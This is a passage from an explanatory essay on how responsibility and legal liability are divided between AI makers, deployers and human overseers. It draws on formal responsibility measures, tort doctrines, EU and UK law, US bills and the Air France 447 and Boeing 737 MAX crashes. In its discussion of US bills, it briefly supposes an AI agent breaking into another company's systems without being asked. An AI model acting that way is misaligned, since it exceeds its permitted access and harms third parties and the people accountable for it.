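Blackstone consistency can also encourage parties to lose evidence. It caps each party's share at the lowest one consistent with the records, and losing a record can only add to the possible versions of events, so the cap can fall but never rise. In the basic case, both parties were careless, and full records would give the maker a share of 50 and the overseer 40. If the logs of the overseer's attention disappear, the overseer may have been careful, in which case the shares would have been 20 and 0, so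 the caps fall to those levels. The maker's share drops by 30 units because evidence of the overseer's carelessness is missing, and the maker may well be the company that stores the logs.

A sensible fix is to protect only those who did not control the records and to resolve doubts against whoever did. In this example, the overseer would still pay nothing, but the maker would pay 50 and gain nothing from the missing logs. The fix deliberately gives up Blackstone consistency for the maker. That axiom makes sense for a driver or a nurse who has no access to the data, but much less for a company that decides what to record.

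### Blame for a choice the overseer could not judge

Overseers can also lack information when they have to decide. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) scores responsibility for each choice from 0 to 1 and shows that three plausible axioms for these scores conflict. The first, an upper bound, requires a score of 0 if the choice was certain to turn out well and every alternative was certain to turn out badly. The second, a lower bound, requires a score of 1 if the choice was certain to turn out badly and every alternative was certain to turn out well. The third requires the same choice to get the same score in situations that the person cannot tell apart.

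The counterexample is two self-driving cars that meet head-on on a two-lane road. They avoid a crash only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. The second car does not know which way the first has gone. If the first went right, moving right is certainly safe and must get a score of 0. If the first went left, moving right certainly causes a crash and must get a score of 1. But because the second car can't tell these situations apart, moving right must get the same score in both, and that score can't be both 0 and 1.

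A reviewer who cannot tell good AI recommendations from bad ones has to guess whether to accept them. Under any rule for assigning blame, then, some reviewers who guessed right will be blamed, some who guessed wrong will be spared, or identical guesses will be judged differently depending on how they turned out.

The conflict applies to outcomes as well as single choices. People should arguably have some way to act that guarantees they bear no responsibility. It also seems that at least one person or group should be partly responsible when harm results from people's choices rather than chance. Hiller and colleagues prove that no rule that treats indistinguishable situations alike can guarantee both.

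They offer one measure for each side of the dilemma. The risk-taking measure is how much worse a choice could turn out than the best available choice, in the scenario least favourable to it. The negligence measure is the choice's risk score minus the lowest risk score of any option. Suppose a car approaches a deer and has a 30% chance of swerving around it. If the car drives straight on, it hits the deer only if the deer stays put. Swerving has a risk score of 0.7, because the deer might have moved anyway, and driving on has a score of 0.3, because the deer might stay. Their negligence scores are 0.4 and 0 respectively. For the two cars on the road, either choice scores 1 for risk-taking and 0 for negligence.

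Negligence seems the fairer measure for a reviewer who can only guess, since none of the reviewer's choices was better than the others. But both measures ignore how likely the other parties are to act well. Hiller and colleagues leave this out partly to avoid excusing people who expected others to do the right thing. If we treat the AI system as another party, a reviewer who accepts the advice of a system that is right 98% of the time gets the same score as one who rejects it. That is hard to accept, because the system's track record may be the best evidence the reviewer has.

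To combine scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$ from a series of choices, Hiller and colleagues use

$$1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots(1 - r_m).$$

An operator who ignores a warning twice, with a score of 0.9 each time, gets a combined score of 0.99. Small lapses also accumulate, so 1,000 skipped checks that score 0.01 each give a combined score of almost 1. Combining scores this way handles routine oversight better than judging each skipped check separately, although the combined score is not a share of damages.

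### Nobody, or several people

Recent work on decisions that people make in turn reaches a similar dilemma. It holds someone responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have guaranteed a different one, which is much the same test as the strategic version of Baier and colleagues' rule. There is a responsibility gap when nobody is responsible for the outcome in this sense, and diffusion when several people are. For example, if the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

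Naumov and Tao proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) that when two parties act in turn and see each other's moves, they can avoid diffusion only if one of them can force any result from the start. With more parties, every procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", in which some party always ends up with the power to choose between all the options. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they proved that a yes-or-no procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided everyone knows what has happened so far. An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, as the procedure for passing US laws does.

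Those theorems cover every outcome, good or bad. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider only bad outcomes and ask whether a fixed order of decisions can prevent both gaps and diffusion. In their example, a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Each dancer chooses from three colours. If they choose independently and neither man matches Ann, there is a gap, because no dancer could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does, which is diffusion. If the men choose first, only Ann can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

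Some problems remain whatever order the parties act in. When harm occurs only if both the maker and the overseer are careless, either can prevent it by being careful, so both are responsible when it happens. When carelessness by either is enough to cause harm and the maker has already been careless, nobody is responsible, because the overseer can no longer prevent the harm and the maker could never have guaranteed that the overseer would be careful. Jiang and Naumov find the same gap in responsibility in US states where a prisoner is spared execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree.

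Whether human review of AI output avoids both problems depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

| Form of review | Harm | Who could have guaranteed a better result? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor can judge the AI's advice and decide either way | Wrong treatment | Doctor only |
| Doctor can decide either way but cannot judge the advice | Wrong treatment | Nobody |
| Doctor can only approve or block what the AI proposes | Unnecessary operation | Doctor and AI side |
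| Doctor can only approve or block what the AI proposes | Necessary operation never proposed | Nobody |

The second row depends on a further condition, that people must know which action would prevent the harm. In Naumov and Tao's example of drawing straws, Bob could have picked the other straw, but we can hardly blame him when he did not know which was which. The last two rows show that a single approval step can have diffusion for one kind of error and a gap for another. Requiring a second doctor's approval would make this worse, because one more person could have stopped the unnecessary operation and still nobody could have guaranteed the necessary one.

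Only the first form of review, in which the human decides last, as Ann does, avoids both problems. The maker then escapes responsibility, as under Baier and colleagues' strategic version. A clear answer can also be unfair. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. By their definition, only the driver who braked is responsible, because driving on would have guaranteed no collision.

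Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as a defect because people who share responsibility may each leave the problem to the others or blame one another afterwards. Sharing responsibility between a doctor and a maker may still be better than always holding the doctor solely responsible. If a division rule fixes their shares, neither can avoid paying by blaming the other.

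## How does the law divide fault between operator, deployer and maker?

Courts were dividing losses between careless parties long before mathematicians proposed formulas for it. They do so mainly through tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. Each tort doctrine determines who pays based on the facts of an accident, so we can read it as a division rule. Tort law also has to deal with the victim, whom the formal rules mostly leave out. The victim bears whatever nobody else pays, and is sometimes the overseer, such as a driver hurt in a car that was steering itself.

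### All or nothing

Under contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness helped cause the harm recovers nothing. The rule goes back to the English case of *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), in which a man rode too fast into a pole that someone had left across the road. If the overseer in the basic case is also the victim, they bear all 90 units of avoidable harm, even though a careful maker would have prevented 80. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still use the rule, with some exceptions.

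Judges soon softened the rule that people whose own carelessness contributed to their loss could recover nothing. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on a highway with its front feet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The owner won because the wagon's driver could still have avoided the animal. This reasoning became the doctrine of last clear chance, which puts the whole loss on whoever had the last opportunity to prevent it. Baier and colleagues' strategic rule gives a similar result when a competent doctor could have caught a software error.

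The doctrine of last clear chance began as a way to let careless victims recover damages from a defendant who could still have avoided the accident. Between a maker and an overseer such as a driver, it would usually favor the maker, who finished the design long before the driver looked away. But automation can change this order, because a car with emergency braking may still be able to stop when it is too late for the driver to react.

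### Percentages of fault

Most American states have replaced these rules with comparative fault, under which a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. England made a similar change in 1945. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, lists two factors for juries to consider: the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware they were of the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. It gives no formula for combining them.

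Comparative fault is designed without symmetry, the requirement that equal contributors receive equal shares. A jury can assign the maker 80% of the fault even if the maker and a hurried nurse contributed equally to a death. This avoids one of the main objections to the Shapley value, but two juries can reach different percentages on the same evidence.

This way of dividing fault does not avoid the conflict that Triantafyllou and colleagues proved, so a maker that fixes a fault could still owe more than one that ignores it. A jury could avoid this result only by leaving part of the loss with the victim, charging someone whose actions made no difference to the outcome, or judging similar cases differently.

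Many states also bar victims from recovering anything if their own fault reaches 50% or, in some of these states, exceeds 50%. With a loss of 90, an injured driver who is 49% at fault collects 45.9, and one who is 51% at fault collects nothing. Near the threshold, even a small bias in assigning fault can therefore decide whether a driver recovers anything. Juries hear evidence and deliberate, so they may judge differently from the participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, but a shift of blame towards the human as large as the one in those experiments could cost a driver the entire claim.

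### What if one party cannot pay?

A jury's percentages set each party's share of the loss, but the victim may not be able to collect every share. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. The loss is 90, and the jury puts 33% of the fault on the maker and 67% on the driver, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025. Under several liability, the maker owes 29.7 and the driver owes 60.3. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect all 90 from the maker, which can then try to recover 60.3 from the driver. If the driver can pay in full, the pedestrian receives 90 under either rule, and the maker and driver each bear their own share. The table shows what happens if the driver has only 10.

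| Rule | Maker pays | Driver pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 29.7 | 10 | 50.3 |
| Joint and several liability | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Joint and several liability can charge makers far more than their share of fault, as they object, but a maker's share of fault is different from the harm it caused. If the numbers of the basic case apply, a careful maker would have prevented 80 units of harm, so a bill for 80 does not exceed the harm that its carelessness made possible. Someone must bear the risk that a driver cannot pay, and it seems harsh to put that risk on the victim, the only person who did nothing wrong.

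The Restatement describes a compromise in which the other parties at fault, including the victim, take over an unpaid share in proportion to their own fault. Suppose the loss is 90 units, the maker is 33% at fault, the driver 50% and the pedestrian 17%, and the driver cannot pay. The maker and the pedestrian then split the driver's 45 units in the ratio 33 to 17, which doubles the maker's share to 59.4 units and the pedestrian's to 30.6.

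Several liability also gives makers a strong reason to blame the overseer. In many states, a jury can assign fault to someone who is not in court, such as a driver who has already settled. Lawyers call blaming an absent party the empty-chair defence. Each percentage point of fault that the maker shifts to the driver reduces what the maker owes, even if nobody collects that share from the driver.

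### When the overseer is an employee

Many overseers are employees. If an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of the job, the employer must pay, even if it trained and supervised the employee well. The rule deliberately breaks the null-player axiom by making a careful hospital, for example, pay for a nurse's carelessness. It also treats the deployer and the overseer as one payer, much as Burnat and Davidson treat linked accounts as one participant.

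The doctrine can make a hospital pay for a failure that the judgment attributes to a nurse. To win, the patient has to show that the nurse was careless, but not that the hospital gave the nurse forty patients to watch. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own carelessness in staffing or training. The court then examines the hospital's conduct as the deployer, but the patient usually needs more evidence.

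Employers who pay damages for an employee's wrong can sometimes recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), England's highest court allowed this against a lorry driver who had backed into his own father. British insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. Employer liability has two gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover private drivers, who are not driving for an employer, and it requires a wrong by an employee, which an AI system is not. If the software errs and every employee acted reasonably, the victim needs another legal basis for a claim.

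### Defective designs and warnings

Claims against the maker often rely on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The same test applies to instructions and warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites recent cases that treat AI systems as products, including *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead.

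Product liability depends heavily on what the law expects of the user. Under an American rule from 1965, a seller who gives a warning can assume that people will read and follow it. A carmaker that tells drivers to watch the road could then defend its design on the assumption that they always do. With a careful overseer, the bad design in the basic case adds only 20 units. The newer Restatement rejects that assumption where a safer design is reasonable, and it requires manufacturers to account for foreseeable misuse. If inattention is foreseeable, the right comparison is between the two designs with an inattentive driver, and the bad one adds 80 units.

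The doctrine of foreseeable misuse answers part of Elish's complaint, since a maker should expect people who monitor automation to lose attention. But the victim generally still has to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and show that it would have helped, because foreseeable misuse alone does not make a design defective.

Prescription drugs and many medical devices fall under a different rule, known as the learned intermediary rule. The manufacturer meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. The law then treats the manufacturer as careful about warnings, and any remaining carelessness is the doctor's. The rule assumes that the doctor understands the risk and can act on it. That is reasonable for a drug with known side effects, but less so for software whose errors look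 like its correct answers. The Restatement makes an exception where the manufacturer knows or should know that the doctor will not be in a position to reduce the risk. Clinicians who use medical AI have a good deal at stake in whether courts apply that exception to it.

### Does American law already use the Shapley value?

The Restatement recommends dividing a loss in two steps. The jury first divides the harm by causation, separating the parts that different parties or groups caused. It then gives each party a percentage of responsibility for each part that it cannot divide further. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) show that, at least when harm builds up in stages, the result is a weighted Shapley value, with the percentages as the weights.

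One of the Restatement's own examples divides a loss between an operator and a maker. A driver carelessly hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets a door open and a passenger is thrown out. Suppose the passenger would have suffered 30 units of harm if the door had stayed shut, and in fact suffered 90. With $D$ for the driver and $M$ for the maker,

$$v(\{D\}) = 30, \quad v(\{M\}) = 0, \quad v(\{D,M\}) = 90.$$

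The driver alone caused the first 30. Both caused the other 60, because the latch would have done no harm without the crash. If $w_D$ and $w_M$ are their percentages of responsibility for the 60, they pay

$$x_D = 30 + 60\,w_D, \qquad x_M = 60\,w_M.$$

Equal percentages give the ordinary Shapley value, so the driver pays 60 and the maker 30. If the jury assigns 80% to the maker, the driver pays 42 and the maker 48. A jury that skipped the first step and applied 80% to the whole loss would charge the maker 72, which is more than the 60 that the defect added. The Restatement recommends two steps partly to prevent this.

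An English court reasoned similarly in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for about £166,000 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, because the bank's carelessness had led her to the doctors, and the trust responsible for the other 75%.

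| Division | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| The court's weights, 25% and 75% | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

With more than two parties, each stage of the harm falls on those who had acted by then. If three parties in turn add damage of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and their weights are equal, they pay

$$x_1 = d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_3, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_3, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}d_3.$$

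For these sequential cases, Ferey and Dehez derive the Shapley value from efficiency and two conditions that are easier to explain to a judge than Young's. First, what a party pays must not depend on the damage earlier parties did, so the hospital trust never pays for the fall. Second, a party who does no immediate damage pays the same as the next party in line. This second condition fits many design flaws. A confusing alert does no damage until a nurse misreads it, so the maker and the nurse would pay equally unless the court gave them different weights.

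The model's fit with *Webb* is weaker evidence than it looks. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if every group of parties pays at least the harm it would have caused alone, and at most the harm that its absence would have prevented. They show that in sequential cases every unobjectionable division is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights. Any award that charged the bank at least £53,945 and the trust the rest would therefore have fitted the model. The model shows that the court's method is coherent, but it cannot justify making the bank bear 25% of the damages for the amputation rather than 50%.

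The two steps can still work even though most failures of oversight don't happen in distinct stages. In the basic case, a jury would assign 20 units to the maker and 10 to the overseer, then divide the joint 60 between them. If it assigned 75% of the joint units to the maker, the maker's total share would be 65 and the overseer's would be 25.

The method works less well when either lapse alone is enough to cause the harm. In Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, the standard example is two campfires that merge and burn down a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. The Restatement counts both as causes, although neither passes the but-for test. Any division of such a loss is open to objection, because each party would have to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, which is all of it, and at most the damage it added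 to the other's, which is none. The weighted rule also no longer matches the Restatement in these cases. If a jury finds the maker twice as responsible as the overseer for a loss of 90, it will charge the maker 60, while a weighted Shapley value with weights of 2 and 1 charges it only 30.

Ferey and Dehez consider fairness after an accident and set aside incentives to prevent the next one. They note that good incentives may require the first party to bear the cost of both stages and the second party to bear the cost of the second. In *Webb*, the bank would pay £165,953 and the trust £112,008, a total of about £278,000 for a loss of about £166,000. A rule that satisfies efficiency cannot do this, because the shares must add up to the loss. They suggest choosing the unobjectionable division that gives the best incentives, but do not work out which one that is.

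### Europe makes the maker pay first

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will still govern most cars and medical devices in use for years.

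A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. Such a failure could matter in a case about an alarm that doesn't get a driver's attention.

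Article 13 is probably the most important part for dividing responsibility between makers and overseers. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, the third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. A pedestrian hit by a defective car with an inattentive driver can therefore collect all 90 units from the maker, which can then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. But if the inattentive driver is the person who gets hurt, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it altogether.

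Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume whichever the victim shows to be likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

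Unlike Blackstone consistency, these rules resolve doubts against the party that controls the records, so a carmaker gains little by withholding its logs. But if the carmaker never recorded the driver's attention, it has nothing to disclose, and the victim would have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

The directive leaves two large gaps. It covers injury, property damage and data loss that people suffer as private individuals, but not purely financial losses, such as those caused by an unfair loan refusal. It also seldom applies to deployers unless they substantially modify the product, so a hospital that gives its reviewers eight seconds per case can be held liable only under national negligence law.

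The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have filled part of the second gap. If a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, a court could have presumed that this failure led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

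The EU's AI Act sets duties of care for human oversight but gives victims no right to damages. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

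The duties could eventually change how courts divide a loss. If a medical device's screen made effective oversight impossible, the patient could argue that the device broke a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should presume a defect. The error would then look less like the nurse's lapse and more like a product flaw. Until the duties apply, patients can't rely on them to argue that a product is defective.

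### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person who could take over from an authorised self-driving feature is a "user-in-charge". While the feature is in control, that person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and the safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

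The immunity covers only criminal liability. Damages are covered by a separate Act of 2018, under which the car's insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the maker. The victim therefore doesn't have to establish whether the person or the software caused the crash before being paid. The government plans to put the full 2024 scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

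The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user does not do so within a set period. This resembles the certification standard for autopilots that Elish criticises. Whether the Act protects users or creates a new crumple zone will depend on how long that period is and what people can do in it. The immunity also excludes ordinary driver assistance, in which the driver is still legally driving. Most disputes today involve this kind of system.

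### Proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable statute, but members have proposed several that would divide liability in very different ways. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

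A rule based on unintended actions is easiest to apply when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without being asked. It is harder to apply when a person carelessly approved the action. If the approval makes the action intended, a developer could protect itself from liability by adding an approval button. Otherwise, the developer might remain liable and have to seek a contribution from the reviewer.

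The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would divide liability by role. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and deployers for unauthorised modifications or misuse. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The bill's text, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial use, which seems to include a driver or a self-employed doctor.

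The RISE Act, also from 2025, would do nearly the opposite. According to VentureBeat, it would give developers conditional immunity if they disclose information about their models, while doctors and lawyers who use the models would remain liable to their patients and clients. In the basic case, the overseer might then be liable for any harm that better checking would have prevented.

Contracts can undo any of these divisions. For example, a maker that owes a victim 50 units may have sold the system on the condition that the hospital reimburse it. The revised EU directive stops makers from limiting their liability to victims by contract, but it generally lets businesses shift the cost among themselves. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also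 exempt deployers and end users from its new strict liability, but would leave existing negligence law in place.

### Doctrines and axioms

The table treats the loss a victim bears as the victim's share. It omits the learned intermediary rule and the user-in-charge immunity because they determine who counts as careful or who can be prosecuted, and leave other rules to divide the loss. Most doctrines fail performance monotonicity because they satisfy both efficiency and the null-player axiom, and no consistent rule can satisfy all three. Employer liability fails it because it uses comparative fault to divide the loss between the maker and the employee. Product liability satisfies it before the maker seeks contributions from others, as long as courts assume the same overseer when they compare designs. This is because the maker then pays for the harm a better design would have prevented, regardless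 of what anyone else owes.

| Doctrine | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null-player axiom | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Last clear chance | Yes, if someone had the chance | No | Yes | No |
| Comparative fault with several liability | Yes, but the victim bears unpaid shares | Only between parties equally at fault | Yes | No |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | Yes, and the victim is paid if any liable party is solvent | Only between parties equally at fault | Yes | No |
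| Employer liability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Product liability, before contributions | No, harm due only to the overseer is left out | No | Yes | Yes, for the maker |
| The Restatement's two steps | Yes | Only with equal percentages | Yes | No |

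## What do aviation accidents show?

Airliner crashes are a good test of rules for dividing responsibility, because recorders preserve what the aircraft and its crew did second by second and investigators publish what they find. In the cases below, the pilots were the overseers, Airbus and Boeing were the makers, and the airlines were the deployers. The automation was software that did not learn, but the pilots, like many overseers of AI systems, had to watch it and take over when it failed.

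### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered 23 months later and published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, but the flying co-pilot didn't lower the nose enough. The left-hand display showed the wrong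 speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot set full thrust and kept raising the nose until the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall had become much deeper. The software rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. From then on, lowering the nose could restart the warning, and raising the nose could stop it. At least twice, the pilot reacted to the warning's return by pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

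The crew's actions clearly made a difference. In the BEA's simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled slowly to one side but its altitude hardly changed. The design made the crew's task harder, though. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director, which displays lines that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and it was indicating a climb when the stall warning sounded. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

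Thirteen earlier flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed are the best evidence of what other crews would have done. According to the BEA, none of those crews applied the official procedure. Nine had stall warnings, and it appears from a wider set of reports that many crews thought such warnings made no sense. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within safe limits, and their altitude varied by only about a thousand feet, apart from some deliberate descents. The crew of flight 447 therefore made some mistakes that were normal for the situation and one abnormal mistake, the steep climb.

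Elish treats the case as a moral crumple zone. She points out that American news outlets repeated the BEA's phrase about a loss of "cognitive control" and put the pilots in the headlines, while CNN did not mention the faulty probes until the second half of its story. Decades earlier, an aviation expert had promoted Airbus's first computer-controlled airliner as smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that long hours of monitoring and controls that hid each pilot's inputs from the other made it hard for them to use it.

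### Seventeen years in the French courts

Investigating judges dropped the criminal case in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. The trial court found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). After a second trial in late 2025, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court.

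Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus: it displayed no message explaining the failure, had no suitable stall recovery procedure, underestimated the danger of losing airspeed data and was slow to inform airlines. The court also faulted Air France for training its crews inadequately and failing to act on their reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash.

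Two of these findings are open to dispute. The court faulted Airbus for classifying the loss of airspeed data as "major" instead of "hazardous". A "hazardous" classification would have grounded the aircraft. But after the crash, test pilots from the European regulator tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" classification. This is weak support for Airbus, because handling a failure is easier for a test pilot who expects it than for a co-pilot surprised by it at night. The court also relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned at about that height. If the BEA is right, the captain could not have changed the outcome after he returned, and a better recovery procedure would have helped only in the minute before.

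The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). This does not follow from the faults it listed, because it can be certain that a company contributed to a crash even when the pilots did too. The pilots were dead and not on trial, so the court did not need to work out their share.

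### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on flight 447 stopped working and left the crew to fly, whereas automation on two Boeing 737 MAX flights kept working and pushed the nose down. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On Lion Air 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS acted as if a stall were near. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go. The captain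 countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak.

Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about how the system worked.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement, if necessary by switching off the motors that moved the tail. Federal guidance allowed about four seconds to respond. In 2020, a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

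In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the faulty sensor, which also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB found that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear instructions on how to account for several alarms at once.

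Early accounts put more weight on the pilots. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that crews had not completely followed the procedures, and a senior member of Congress suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. They had some evidence on their side. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the tail motors and landed safely. But that crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. It also left an incomplete report of the fault, so mechanics did not fix it, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). (KNKT is Indonesia's accident investigation authority.)

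The Ethiopian crew did know about MCAS, because Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions after the first crash. As instructed, the pilots switched off the motors that move the tail. They then had to move it with a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn at the speed they were flying. They switched the motors back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA objected that the investigators had neglected the crew's part, including the failure to reduce engine power, which had let the speed build up.

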